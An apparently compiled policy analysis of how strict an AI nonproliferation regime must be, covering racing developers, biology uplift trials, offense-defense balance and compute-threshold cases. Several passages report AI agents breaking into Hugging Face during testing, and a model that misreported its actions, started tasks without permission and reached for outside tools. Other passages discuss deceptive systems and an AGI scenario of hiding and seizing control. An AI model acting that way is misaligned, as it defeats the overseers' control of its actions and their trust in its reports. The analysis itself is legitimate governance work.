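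A reckless or racing developer does not want a catastrophe either, but accepts more risk in order to finish first. This can seem responsible to the developer. Suppose it puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent if it builds first and 20 per cent if its rival does, and thinks the rival is 90 per cent likely to go ahead if it stops. Stopping then carries an 18 per cent risk of catastrophe, compared with 10 per cent for building. The rival may make the same calculation about the first developer. Both then build, although each would prefer that neither did. According to Scher and colleagues, Elon Musk has indicated that he joined the race because he believed it would happen without him.

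Appeals to conscience are therefore weak here, and proof that rivals have also stopped is much more useful. If a developer is mainly after profit, penalties can work as well. It gains by skipping a safety measure if

saving > chance of detection × penalty

If skipping the measure saves $1 billion and auditors catch one violation in five, the penalty must exceed $5 billion to deter the violation. If auditors catch two in five, the threshold falls to $2.5 billion. The power to stop a training run may deter a racing developer more than a fine, because stopping the run takes away the lead the developer was trying to gain.

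Malicious actors don't apply for licences, and some don't fear punishment. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, expected an apocalypse that its own members would survive. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, notes that it had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some with scientific expertise. Governments can deny such a group chips, model weights and laboratory materials, detect its plans, and use force. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, the research organisation RAND recommends combining limits on access to AI, screening of precursor materials, detection of misuse, and deterrence. The leaders of a hostile state, however, usually want to survive and hold on to power, so threats of retaliation can restrain them.

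### Intent and the state of alignment

How strict the regime must be also depends on whether reliable alignment methods exist and how much they burden a project. A method might take little extra effort, or it might add a year and let a rival overtake. The table assumes that the system is powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. Each cell gives the least strict regime that would probably be enough if every capable actor were of the corresponding kind.

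| Actor | No reliable alignment method | Reliable but expensive method | Reliable and cheap method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Halt for all, with enough monitoring for each to trust the others | Common standards, shared test results, outside review | Publication of the method, incident reports |
| Reckless or racing | Enforced halt, with compute limits, chip tracking and inspections | Licences, audits, power to stop a run | Legal minimum standard, liability |
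| Malicious | Enforced halt, plus denial of chips and existing weights, intelligence work and force | Denial of chips and weights, customer checks, intelligence work and force; trusted developers may continue | The same as with an expensive method |

Real populations include careful, racing and malicious actors, so a government has to meet the strictest requirements that apply to anyone able to build or obtain the system. The money and time needed for alignment matter most for racing developers. They may accept a method that adds 2 per cent to the cost of training but skip one that doubles training time, unless the law makes their rivals use it too. Making alignment faster and less expensive does little to reduce the threat from malicious actors, because a method that makes a system do what its owner wants works for them as well.

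### How far developers restrained themselves in 2026

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is the best recent evidence of how a developer responds when its own systems alarm it. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to deploy. Стандарт's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара* reports that OpenAI used the time to strengthen security, isolation and monitoring, and said it was ready to slow down again. Miranda (2026), in *OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados*, links the pause to risks the company had found in Astra, its next model.

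In late September, OpenAI called off the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). According to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), the model misreported its own actions more often than its predecessor had, started tasks without permission, and tried to reach outside tools when this could be unsafe. The news came a day before OpenAI's annual developers' conference, an awkward time to withdraw a product, so the decision is evidence of restraint.

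OpenAI's restraint applied mainly to what it released to customers, however. In Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, says the company has "an extremely high bar" for models it ships to users. InfoCity reports that OpenAI had also paused training of its most promising models, but not of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company plans to put Astra's base through more reinforcement learning and build further GPT-6 models from it. This is a reasonable way to fix a faulty product, but it would offer little protection against a model that was dangerous inside the company.

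Anthropic moved the other way in February 2026, when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Under this rule, two closely matched companies would both continue development, even if each thought its own safeguards inadequate.

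A developer that pauses alone may hand the lead to someone less careful. In September, Anthropic executives called for AI developers in general to slow down, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the idea. That fits the pattern of developers who would accept a slower pace if it also applied to their rivals, which is a reason to make the slower pace a binding rule.

A regime can therefore expect some leading companies to delay a model for weeks or months when their own tests reveal a problem. OpenAI took these steps under heavy public scrutiny, after an embarrassing break-in, and decided itself when each pause would end. No company has shown that it would give up its main business for years while rivals continued. Self-restraint also depends on tests revealing the fault, as they did with GPT-6.1 Astra, so a model that behaved well in testing and badly afterwards would not prompt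 a delay.

### How much AI helps people who intend harm

Successful biological attacks are very rare. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* attributes this partly to how few people both want to carry one out and have the expertise to do it. AI could increase their number. Suppose one person in a million would attempt mass murder with a pathogen and one in 10,000 has the skill. If the two traits are independent, a world of 8 billion people contains about one person with both. If AI gave the skill to one person in a hundred, there would be 80. These numbers are invented, and the traits are not always independent, as Aum's recruitment of scientists shows, but the example illustrates why it matters so much whether AI can make novices competent.

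Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned half to use leading AI models and the internet, and the other half to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus of a kind used in gene therapy.

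Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) finished all the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). This difference could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on cell culture, where 69 per cent succeeded compared with 55 per cent of the other group, and got further through the intermediate steps of most tasks. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

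The trial is good evidence against a very large benefit from mid-2025 models, but it was too small to rule out a moderate one. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Active Site, which ran the trial, notes in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could swing the main result. The participants also had a fully equipped laboratory, which an attacker would have to obtain. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

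How long the finding will hold depends on why the novices failed. One explanation is that laboratory work takes manual skill that text cannot teach, which fits with both groups rating YouTube as their most helpful resource. Another is that the models often gave wrong advice, which RAND and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio found when they analyzed the participants' conversations, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, but novices would still lack the manual skill.

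Results from written tests are much more worrying. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that experts averaged 22 per cent on a virology troubleshooting test, novices using AI scored 28 per cent, and the latest models alone scored 55 to 61 per cent. Refusals may not be much of an obstacle, since about nine in ten participants in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) had little difficulty despite the models' safeguards.

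Developers' assessments have become more serious since the trial's models came out. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their precautions because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. In June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* went further, stating that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic still judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping create novel chemical or biological weapons. These are the company's own judgments, and there seems to be no published laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models.

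The measures a regime needs depend on whether AI mainly helps well-resourced groups or novices. Well-resourced groups are few, and intelligence agencies can watch for them as they buy equipment and recruit staff. If novices gain the most, there are too many people to watch, and the regime has to keep the capability itself out of reach. Current evidence is stronger for help to well-resourced groups. Companies already vet users who want access to advanced biological capabilities, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), but some malicious users gain access to ordinary products. The newspaper also reports University of Cambridge research that found Boko Haram militants used several chatbots for purposes including designing explosive devices.

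Vetting fails once people can download the weights. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an open model far more helpful for obtaining pandemic agents, as Nielsen recounts in *ASI existential risk*.

### Whether solving alignment makes proliferation worse

Most alignment research aims to make a system do what its developer or user wants. If it succeeds, anyone who obtains a powerful system, including someone who intends harm, can use it for their own ends. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (Herd, 2024) describes how this could end in disaster with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems with human-level ability across most tasks.

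Herd expects the first AGIs to follow orders, because obedience is probably easier to build than good values and the people in charge will prefer it. The owners of the first AGI could try to stop everyone else from building one, but the sabotage and surveillance this requires might fail or start a nuclear war. If they hold back, more and more people acquire systems that can improve themselves. Eventually one owner orders a system to hide, grow stronger and seize control. Each owner also has reason to fear that another will strike first.

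Nielsen reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone seeks world domination. Nielsen argues that the basic danger is the power that deep scientific understanding gives to whoever has it, and that controlling the system does not remove that danger. Alignment work also speeds up development, Nielsen adds, by making AI easier to sell. The leading example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer. It made ChatGPT polite enough for a mass market, and the product's success helped start the current AI race.

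Developers could align systems with humanity's interests instead of their owners' orders, so that the systems refuse to take part in an attack. Esvelt's result suggests that someone with the weights could cheaply remove such a refusal, so this works only while the weights are secure. A reader of Herd's essay was more hopeful, arguing that every owner would have an extremely capable adviser. If a race to strike first were likely to end in disaster, the systems could warn their owners and suggest ways to cooperate. This would help with owners who want to survive, but not with a group like Aum.

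Another reader objected that if the first attacker can win, the first owner should also be able to stop everyone else, so the systems need not spread at all. Herd answered that such an act might be possible but so dangerous that the owners put it off. The objection still has some force, because it means that proliferation would be partly a choice by the leading states. Other readers doubted that attackers would have such a large advantage outside biology.

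Nielsen's claim about speed is harder to assess. Better alignment makes AI more profitable, but it also lowers the chance that developers lose control, and nobody has measured which effect is larger. Nielsen does not propose abandoning alignment and accepts that control may well be useful. He objects that many researchers treat it as the whole problem and neglect institutions and defenses outside the AI companies.

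After the discussion, Herd concluded that the world could probably survive a handful of such systems under a few governments, but not indefinitely. The formula for many independent actors helps show why. If each of five owners has a 0.5 per cent chance of attacking in any year, the chance of at least one attack within ten years is 22 per cent. With fifty owners, the chance is 22 per cent in a single year. Herd hopes that the first governments to hold such a system will see this, forbid anyone else to build one, and share the benefits widely enough for other countries to accept the ban.

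Scher and colleagues want far more caution before that point, but they too treat alignment as only part of the problem. Their conditions for ending the halt may include both years of success in alignment research and strong controls on misuse and proliferation. Governments would then have to tighten security around model weights while relaxing the limits on training. If they relaxed the limits first, the new systems could spread before the controls were ready.

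## The balance of offense and defense and how much spread can be tolerated

A regime can let dangerous capabilities spread eventually if hospitals, power companies and health authorities can use AI to protect themselves about as well as attackers can use it against them. It then only has to delay the spread until the defenses are ready. Whether delay is enough depends on the offense-defense balance, which is the cost of attacking compared with the cost of defending against the attack. Where no affordable defense exists, the regime has to keep the capability away from attackers indefinitely.

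### How much delay controls must supply

Count from the day a developer first has a dangerous capability. If defenders need D months to prepare for it, and wide access follows L months after that day, controls must supply

D − L months

of further delay, or none if L is larger than D. For example, suppose a new model can find ways into hospital computer systems. The hospitals need 18 months to replace their weakest systems, and a comparable model with open weights would normally appear after 5. Controls must then hold back access for another 13 months. If researchers see the capability coming 3 months early and the hospitals start at once, the figure falls to 10.

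The fastest route to a capability determines L. Attackers might use published weights, stolen weights, a model they trained themselves or a company's poorly guarded product. Delaying publication for a year therefore achieves little if a thief takes the weights in the second month. D depends on the slowest defender that matters, because attackers can choose their targets. D also grows if defenders must prepare for several threats at once. If a new capability appears every 6 months and each takes 18 months to prepare for, defenders are always working on three.

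### Why better tools for both sides may help attackers first

Attackers and defenders will often have the same AI, but their gains won't necessarily cancel out. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, found that the result depends on how much both sides invest. For example, a wall along half a border is almost useless because an army can go round it. Extending the wall along the whole border much more than doubles its value, because it may then stop the army.

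They apply this idea to zero-days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. Suppose a system has N flaws. Both sides search independently and at random, and the attacker finds a of them while the defender finds b. The defender misses any given flaw with probability (N − b)/N, so the attacker can expect to have

a × (N − b)/N zero-days

The table shows the result for a system with ten flaws when both sides find the same number.

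| Flaws each side finds | Zero-days the attacker can expect |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

At first, better tools help the attacker, because the two sides mostly find different flaws. Once each side finds more than half of the flaws, further improvement helps the defender, who then misses fewer of them. A head start also helps the defender. If the attacker has found five of ten flaws, it can expect 2.5 zero-days when the defender has also found five, but only one when the defender has found eight.

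The basic pattern held when Garfinkel and Dafoe changed the model in several ways. If both sides use similar tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which favours the defender. But the model leaves out two things that favour the attacker. Companies keep releasing software with new flaws, and a flaw the defender has found stays dangerous until someone writes a fix and users install it. Nobody knows how many flaws real systems contain, so we can't tell from the model whether today's software is before or after the turning point.

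The same pattern is likely in other conflicts if a defender can cover every weak point and doing so stops nearly every attack. Missile defense probably fails the first condition, because large numbers of interceptors would get in one another's way. Suppose each interceptor destroys its target 80 per cent of the time and every surviving missile hits. Ten missiles against ten interceptors then produce two hits on average, and 100 against 100 produce 20, so more investment by both sides keeps helping the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens for later work.

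Historical death rates in conflict are weak grounds for reassurance about new weapons. *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (Tabarrok, 2023) draws on a graph of these rates that shows no clear long-run trend, despite many new weapons. A reply, *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, rightly objects that deaths in conflict do not measure the balance. Nuclear weapons have killed nobody in war since 1945, mainly because states are afraid to use them, not because anyone can stop a large attack. We can also learn little from wars between states about what small groups could do with new weapons.

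### The case for preparing instead of preventing

Several writers conclude that governments should work mainly on shortening D, the time defenders need, rather than on lengthening L. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue that controlling which systems people build becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such controls block good uses along with bad ones. They urge societies to adapt, by which they mean reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of spread.

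In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, makes a similar argument against the proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues to keep dangerous AI from terrorists. She accepts that AI could help terrorists kill thousands or millions of people and that present defenses are inadequate. But she expects that a permanent effort to stop such AI from spreading would fail and would damage freedom.

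The argument depends on what a policy is meant to control. A policy aimed at the most advanced systems of the day can focus on the few developers with enormous computing clusters. A policy against misuse has to block a fixed capability, such as helping a novice make smallpox, and that capability gets cheaper every year after someone first achieves it. Toner compares this to a world where building a nuclear bomb takes less and less uranium. Eventually the authorities would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

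Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. During that time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. They can train power grid operators, plan recovery from large cyberattacks, screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and prepare to produce vaccines quickly. Governments can extend the buffer by modestly delaying access, or start it earlier by forecasting capabilities better. Toner believed in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens, although the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models found no clear benefit to novices.

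Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, calls a related philosophy "d/acc", short for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. Its supporters want to speed up technologies that are better at protecting than at destroying, without giving more power to a central authority. Buterin explains in *d/acc* (2025) that the main attraction is not having to assume the right people are in charge. A government strong enough to stop everyone else from building dangerous technology may make serious mistakes or become the danger itself. Buterin's examples of mistakes by those in charge include the World Health Organization taking years to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air.

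Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 that might have been five times worse than Covid but fades within two months. Buildings filter their air, pocket devices detect the virus, and about 60 per cent of people follow basic advice. This is more plausible than it may sound because the effects of partial defenses multiply. Suppose each infected person would otherwise infect three others. If filters halve that number and masks and isolation cut the remainder by 40 per cent, each infected person infects 0.9 others on average and the outbreak shrinks.

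Buterin concedes that society may not have time to build all this if dangerous AI is only a few years away. One remedy would be legal liability, including for the owners of equipment that an AI hacks in the process of causing a catastrophe, which would give them a strong reason to secure it. If that were too weak, he would support creating a way to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed a permit every week. He regards both measures as stopgaps, because whatever needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

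Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model's safety depends mainly on its context and that the main defenses belong where attacks arrive. Email filters and secure browsers, for example, stop many fraudulent messages whether a person or a model wrote them. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they also argue that nonproliferation makes society more fragile. If a government relies on keeping models scarce, one leak of weights can defeat its main protection. If many products use the same few models, one flaw exposes them all, much as flaws in Microsoft Windows let worms spread in the 2000s. Restrictions may also keep powerful tools from defenders while determined attackers train their own.

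Many of the measures they recommend, such as early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, would help whatever AI turns out to be like. They acknowledge that others, such as promoting open models, could make a superintelligence harder to control, so they would pursue those cautiously and be ready to change course.

A follow-up essay, Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), points out that automated tools have for years been better than people at finding some kinds of software flaw. Anyone could download these tools, and they became standard equipment for defenders. The essay also acknowledges that earlier transitions were painful. Fifteen-year-olds brought down leading websites in the early years of the internet, and many schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended.

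### Whether preparation needs enforcement behind it

Researchers at MIRI reply that AI will probably lead to at least one technology that gives attackers a lasting advantage, and that one may be enough for a catastrophe. Defenders have to succeed against every such weapon, so the risk grows with the number of weapons, just as it does with the number of independent actors. If AI makes ten new kinds of weapon possible, and each has a 10 per cent chance of having no practical defense, the chance that at least one has none is 65 per cent. These numbers are invented, and the chances may not be independent, as the calculation assumes.

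MIRI's researchers also argue that defense may lose at first and win later. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's software model, the defender is safe after finding all ten flaws but is in the most danger after finding five. While a company can recover from a bad year of break-ins, a society may not recover from a pandemic that starts before its defenses are ready.

Other supporters of nonproliferation say that preparation helps but isn't enough on its own. One of their examples is mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary life, which they fear could threaten everyone on Earth. A government might try to control the ingredients of such a weapon instead of the AI that could design it, but if the ingredients were common, it might have to monitor every biology laboratory and supply order. That could be more intrusive than controlling advanced AI. Someone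 must also keep the models from spreading while defenses are being built, because nobody can recall published weights.

This is a strong argument for a period of enforced delay. It supports a permanent ban only if some dangerous weapons never have a defense. Preparation also affects how much a regime has to forbid. If a country can withstand an engineered flu but not mirror life, it can allow models that could help design the flu but not mirror life, and restrict the more capable ones.

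Enforcement is also dangerous, because officials who can stop everyone else from using powerful AI hold a great deal of power themselves. Supporters of nonproliferation accept this danger and look for ways to share political control over a small number of systems. Buterin would spread control of the technology itself, which protects better against a bad government but is riskier if one user can cause a catastrophe.

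### What happened with cryptography

Cryptography is the best-known case of a government trying and failing to contain a powerful kind of software. For about thirty years after the Second World War, the US government had a near-monopoly on advanced encryption, partly because the work required very expensive machines. In the late 1970s, academic researchers published RSA and other new methods. RSA ran too slowly on ordinary people's computers for much use until the early 1990s.

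The government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed that products include a way for officials to read private messages, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released an encryption program. The courts and the executive branch eventually rolled back the restrictions. Kapoor and Narayanan note that encryption then became the foundation of online banking and shopping.

People on both sides of the AI debate can use the history of encryption controls. It supports the view that controls fail once a technology is cheap and easy to copy. But the failure did little harm because encryption mainly protects its users. Each extra bit in an encryption key doubles the work for an attacker who tries every possible key, while adding almost no work for the user. If faster computers had made codes easier to break than to strengthen, the spread of the same research would have exposed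 banks, governments and private citizens to constant attack.

People can use AI both to protect and to attack, so the cryptography case does not show whether AI will help defenders or attackers more. It is also an imperfect guide to whether controls can work. By the 1990s, anyone with a home computer could run strong encryption, whereas training a leading AI model still takes tens of thousands of specialised chips. The comparison is closer for published models, which people can copy as easily as they copied encryption programs.

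### How long the buffer is

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months overall. In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, put two Chinese models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. Both figures are averages over tests, so a particular dangerous skill may spread faster or slower than average. Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap at a few months at most and conclude that governments should use that time to prepare.

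A few months may be enough to protect the best-run computer systems. A software company can write an urgent fix in days, and many phones and browsers install updates automatically. Other systems take much longer. In May 2017, the WannaCry worm disrupted British hospitals two months after Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw it used. Some industrial equipment runs for decades on software that its owners rarely update, and using AI to find flaws faster does not by itself get that equipment replaced.

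Biological defenses usually take longer still. The first Covid vaccines arrived exceptionally fast, reaching the public about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, but by then the virus had spread around the world. Researchers have worked for decades on a universal flu vaccine, one of the defenses Toner suggests, without bringing one to market. Better ventilation works against many airborne diseases, but installing it in most public buildings would take years.

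If defenders need longer to prepare, a regime must be much stricter, because the compute needed to train a dangerous model keeps falling while they work. The table assumes that such a model first takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train and that open models would normally match it after four months. The last two columns give the smallest training run that officials must be able to stop by the time the defenses are ready, where r is the factor by which the compute requirement falls each year.

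| Time defenders need | Extra delay required | Smallest run to stop, r = 3 | Smallest run to stop, r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | None | None | None |
| 12 months | 8 months | 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 24 months | 20 months | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 60 months | 56 months | 4.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 10²¹ FLOP |

To gain a year, officials need to stop training runs that would take thousands of H100s for 100 days, but to gain five years, they must stop runs that would take about 120 H100s for 100 days at r = 3, or one H100 for a month at r = 10. Throughout that time, they must also keep the original weights from being stolen or published. Defenses that take five years to build therefore help little unless governments also slow research or impose very intrusive controls on hardware.

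### Cyberattacks

Defenders have several advantages against cyberattacks. They can examine their own code and correct a flaw in millions of copies at once. They can also use better models than most attackers have, because the largest developers usually reach new capabilities first. A regime can strengthen this last advantage by giving software makers and critical services early access to each new model.

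Open models can already build working browser attacks, so defenders have lost some of their lead time. For most new cyber capabilities, though, controls that delay wide access by several months to two years are probably enough, if governments use the time to secure hospitals, power grids and other systems that are slow to patch. If they don't, the delay achieves little. Kapoor and Narayanan think American governments have neglected this work because it needs money and cooperation from many agencies, while the executive can restrict a few AI companies with just an order.

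### Biological attacks

The balance is less favourable to defenders in biology. People can't install an update against a new virus, and a vaccine designed for one pathogen may not work against another. But an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore propose screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials and paying trusted experts to look for gaps in these checks. Governments can probably do this much sooner than they can develop vaccines or refit buildings.

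Screening is less useful against a state or a well-equipped group that can make its own DNA. Until broader defenses exist, the weights of models that can substantially help such groups with pandemic agents need tight control, probably for years. Controls that cover only models with this ability can leave most other AI unrestricted. Developers would have to test for the ability before publishing any weights, and a model that passed could still become dangerous if someone trained it further.

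### AI systems acting against their developers

An adaptation buffer offers little protection if the attacker is the AI system itself. The system has its capabilities as soon as anyone does, so L is zero, and the defenses must be ready before it can act freely. Toner explicitly excludes this danger from the argument for adaptation, because humans have long experience with people misusing dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than themselves.

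Narayanan and Kapoor are more optimistic, arguing in *AI as Normal Technology* that secure infrastructure protects against misaligned systems as well as human attackers. They also expect a system that misreads its instructions to fail in minor jobs before anyone trusts it with important ones. They regard deception, in which a system behaves well until it has enough power to do harm, as an engineering problem, and note that developers can inspect a model's internals and use other AI to help detect it. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero.

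The break-in at Hugging Face is evidence against relying on gradual trust alone, because it happened during testing, before anyone had approved the agents for real work. Where containment and monitoring still work, a regime could require them and let development continue. If a system can defeat them, nobody yet knows how long adequate defenses would take to develop, so D is unknown and a regime could not set an end date for the delay.

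## From a set of assumptions to a regime: worked cases

To decide how strict a regime must be, a government has to consider the threat parameters together, because no single parameter determines the answer. For example, weak defenses matter little if nobody can build a dangerous system, and even a thousand capable builders are tolerable if defenders can stop whatever they build.

### How the parameters combine

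The compute requirement and the pace of progress determine n, the number of actors who could build a dangerous system. Their intentions and their care determine p, the chance that each one does so. The offense-defense balance determines h, the chance that defenses then fail and a catastrophe follows. If the actors are independent,

P(catastrophe) = 1 − (1 − p × h)ⁿ

If five actors are able to build, each has a 1 per cent chance of doing so, and defenses fail one time in ten, the chance of catastrophe is 0.5 per cent. If no defense works, it rises to 4.9 per cent, because any actor that builds then causes a catastrophe. If defenses still fail one time in ten but cheaper training raises the number of able actors to 100, it is 9.5 per cent.

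Who counts towards n depends on when the harm arises. If it arises in training, n includes only actors with enough chips to train. Once dangerous weights are public, n includes everyone who can run a copy. It may also include people who can fine-tune a model that is harmless today. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used in pre-training. Fine-tuning a public model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP would therefore typically take less than 10²³ FLOP, which eight H100s can perform in a year.

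The parameters also make one another worse. Barnett lists fifteen developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, and marks how each affects the others. Chips that officials cannot find, for example, make both training spread across many sites and better methods more dangerous, because there is more unmonitored hardware to use them on. Barnett rates five of the fifteen as almost impossible to reverse, including algorithmic progress. Others, such as a state's refusal to admit inspectors, are easier to reverse, so governments have less reason to act on them first.

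### Why the average is a poor guide

A catastrophe can come about in several ways, and a regime has to deal with the most likely of them. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 0.2 per cent from a secret training run, 0.1 per cent from stolen weights and 20 per cent from misuse of an open model. The chance that at least one happens is just over 20 per cent, although the average of the three is under 7 per cent. A regime that eliminated secret runs and theft would still leave a 20 per cent risk.

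Averages also mislead when a value is uncertain. If danger is equally likely to begin at 10²⁴ or 10²⁸ FLOP, a regime designed for the midpoint, 10²⁶, has a 50% chance of failing.

Planning for the worst value anyone can imagine would always lead to surveillance of home computers, but governments that accept a 1 per cent risk can ignore extreme values whose combined probability is well below 1 per cent. The most demanding parameter sets the regime only where no other parameter offsets it. A good value can offset a bad one when both affect the same danger. Very strong defenses, for example, can make up for a large number of builders.

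### Five illustrations

The values in these cases are invented. In each case, the regime must keep the chance of catastrophe below 1 per cent for three years, against a violator willing to train for a year. At 40 per cent utilization, one H100 performs about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP in a year. In the first three cases, a regime lasts until the compute requirement falls to the largest run that officials could miss.

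| Case | Least sufficient regime | How long it lasts | Change that would loosen it | Change that would tighten it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Danger at 10²⁸ FLOP, requirement falls 3-fold a year, five builders, strong defense | Licences, inspection of large data centers, satellite searches | 4.0 years | Defenses fail only once in 100 | Defenses always fail |
| 2. The same, but the requirement falls 16-fold a year | The same, plus a register that leaves nobody with more than 200 untracked chips | 3.0 years | Progress slows to 4-fold a year | Danger begins at 10²⁷ FLOP |
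| 3. Danger at 10²⁵ FLOP, 3-fold a year, scattered training works | A register of nearly all AI chips, with a limit of 16 untracked chips per owner | 3.5 years | Scattered training stops working | Progress speeds up to 16-fold a year |
| 4. Dangerous weights are public and run on 16 chips | Monitoring of all clusters that can run the model, plus defenses at likely targets | Until the model runs on fewer chips | Harm requires 1,000 chips at once | The model runs on a gaming computer |
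| 5. Consumer hardware is enough to train a dangerous system | Monitoring of home computers and their users | Unknown | Defenses fail only once in 1,000 | None; this is already the strictest regime |

### Very large training runs

A run of 10²⁸ FLOP is several times larger than the rough estimate for GPT-6 Astra. It would keep about 790,000 H100s busy for a year and cost about $25 billion, so only a few developers could attempt it. With the values in the first case, the chance of catastrophe is 0.5 per cent, and licensing is enough.

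Satellites reliably find sites of 10,000 H100s or more, so the largest run officials could miss is about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At r = 3, the requirement falls to that level in four years. By then a violator needs only about $310 million of chips, which far more than five actors can afford. If a state can hide 100,000 H100s, the four years shrink to less than two.

The result depends heavily on how often the defenses fail. If they fail only once in 100 attacks, each developer could have a 20 per cent chance of going ahead and the total risk would still be 1 per cent, so reporting rules might replace licences. If they always fail, each developer's chance must stay below 0.2 per cent, and governments would probably have to halt such runs altogether.

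In the second case, the requirement falls 16-fold a year, which is Scher's median estimate of how fast followers catch up. The licensing regime then lasts only 1.6 years. To reach three years, officials must eventually stop runs of 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which 190 H100s can complete in a year. They need the chip register from the first day because a small hoard of chips that goes missing in the first year, though not yet dangerous, will be enough for a dangerous run in the third. They would also have to find most of the roughly one million chips with no known owner today, which makes this regime much harder to achieve than the table suggests.

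Slowing progress to about fourfold a year would make the register unnecessary for those three years, but limits on hardware might not slow it that much. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) suggests that only very tight compute caps would dramatically slow algorithmic progress, and that governments would probably have to combine them with other measures, such as legal ones.

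### Small and scattered runs

If danger begins at 10²⁵ FLOP, about 790 H100s could reach that threshold in a year. They would fit in a building that draws less than a megawatt, which satellites would probably miss.

A rule that every cluster of more than 16 chips must register would make that building illegal, but its owner could get around the rule by spreading the training across smaller sites. If the efficiency losses measured in small experiments continue at larger scale, the owner could use about 130 sites, each with 16 chips and therefore legal. This would take about 2,000 chips in total and cost about $63 million. Officials therefore have to count all the chips each owner has, wherever they are.

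Suppose 500 organisations could pay for such a run, each has a one in 1,000 chance of attempting it, and defenses fail one time in ten. The chance of catastrophe is then 4.9 per cent, and the register must stop about four in five of these organisations to reduce it to 1 per cent.

After three years at r = 3, only 29 H100s are needed. The register in the table would still work, but it would have to cover almost every small owner. Governments could instead tolerate hoards of up to 200 chips and restrict research. That looser register lasts 15 months by itself, or three years if research rules keep the yearly fall in the requirement to 1.6-fold. The burden of the strict register falls mostly on small owners, and that of the research rules mostly on scientists. People will disagree about which is less intrusive, and the threat parameters can't be used to decide it.

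### Public weights and home computers

Suppose 1,000 groups have each downloaded a dangerous model and own the 16 chips needed to run it. Each group has a one in 1,000 chance of attempting a catastrophic attack with the model within three years. The chance of at least one attempt is then 63 per cent. To keep the risk of catastrophe to 1 per cent, defenders must stop 99 attacks in 100.

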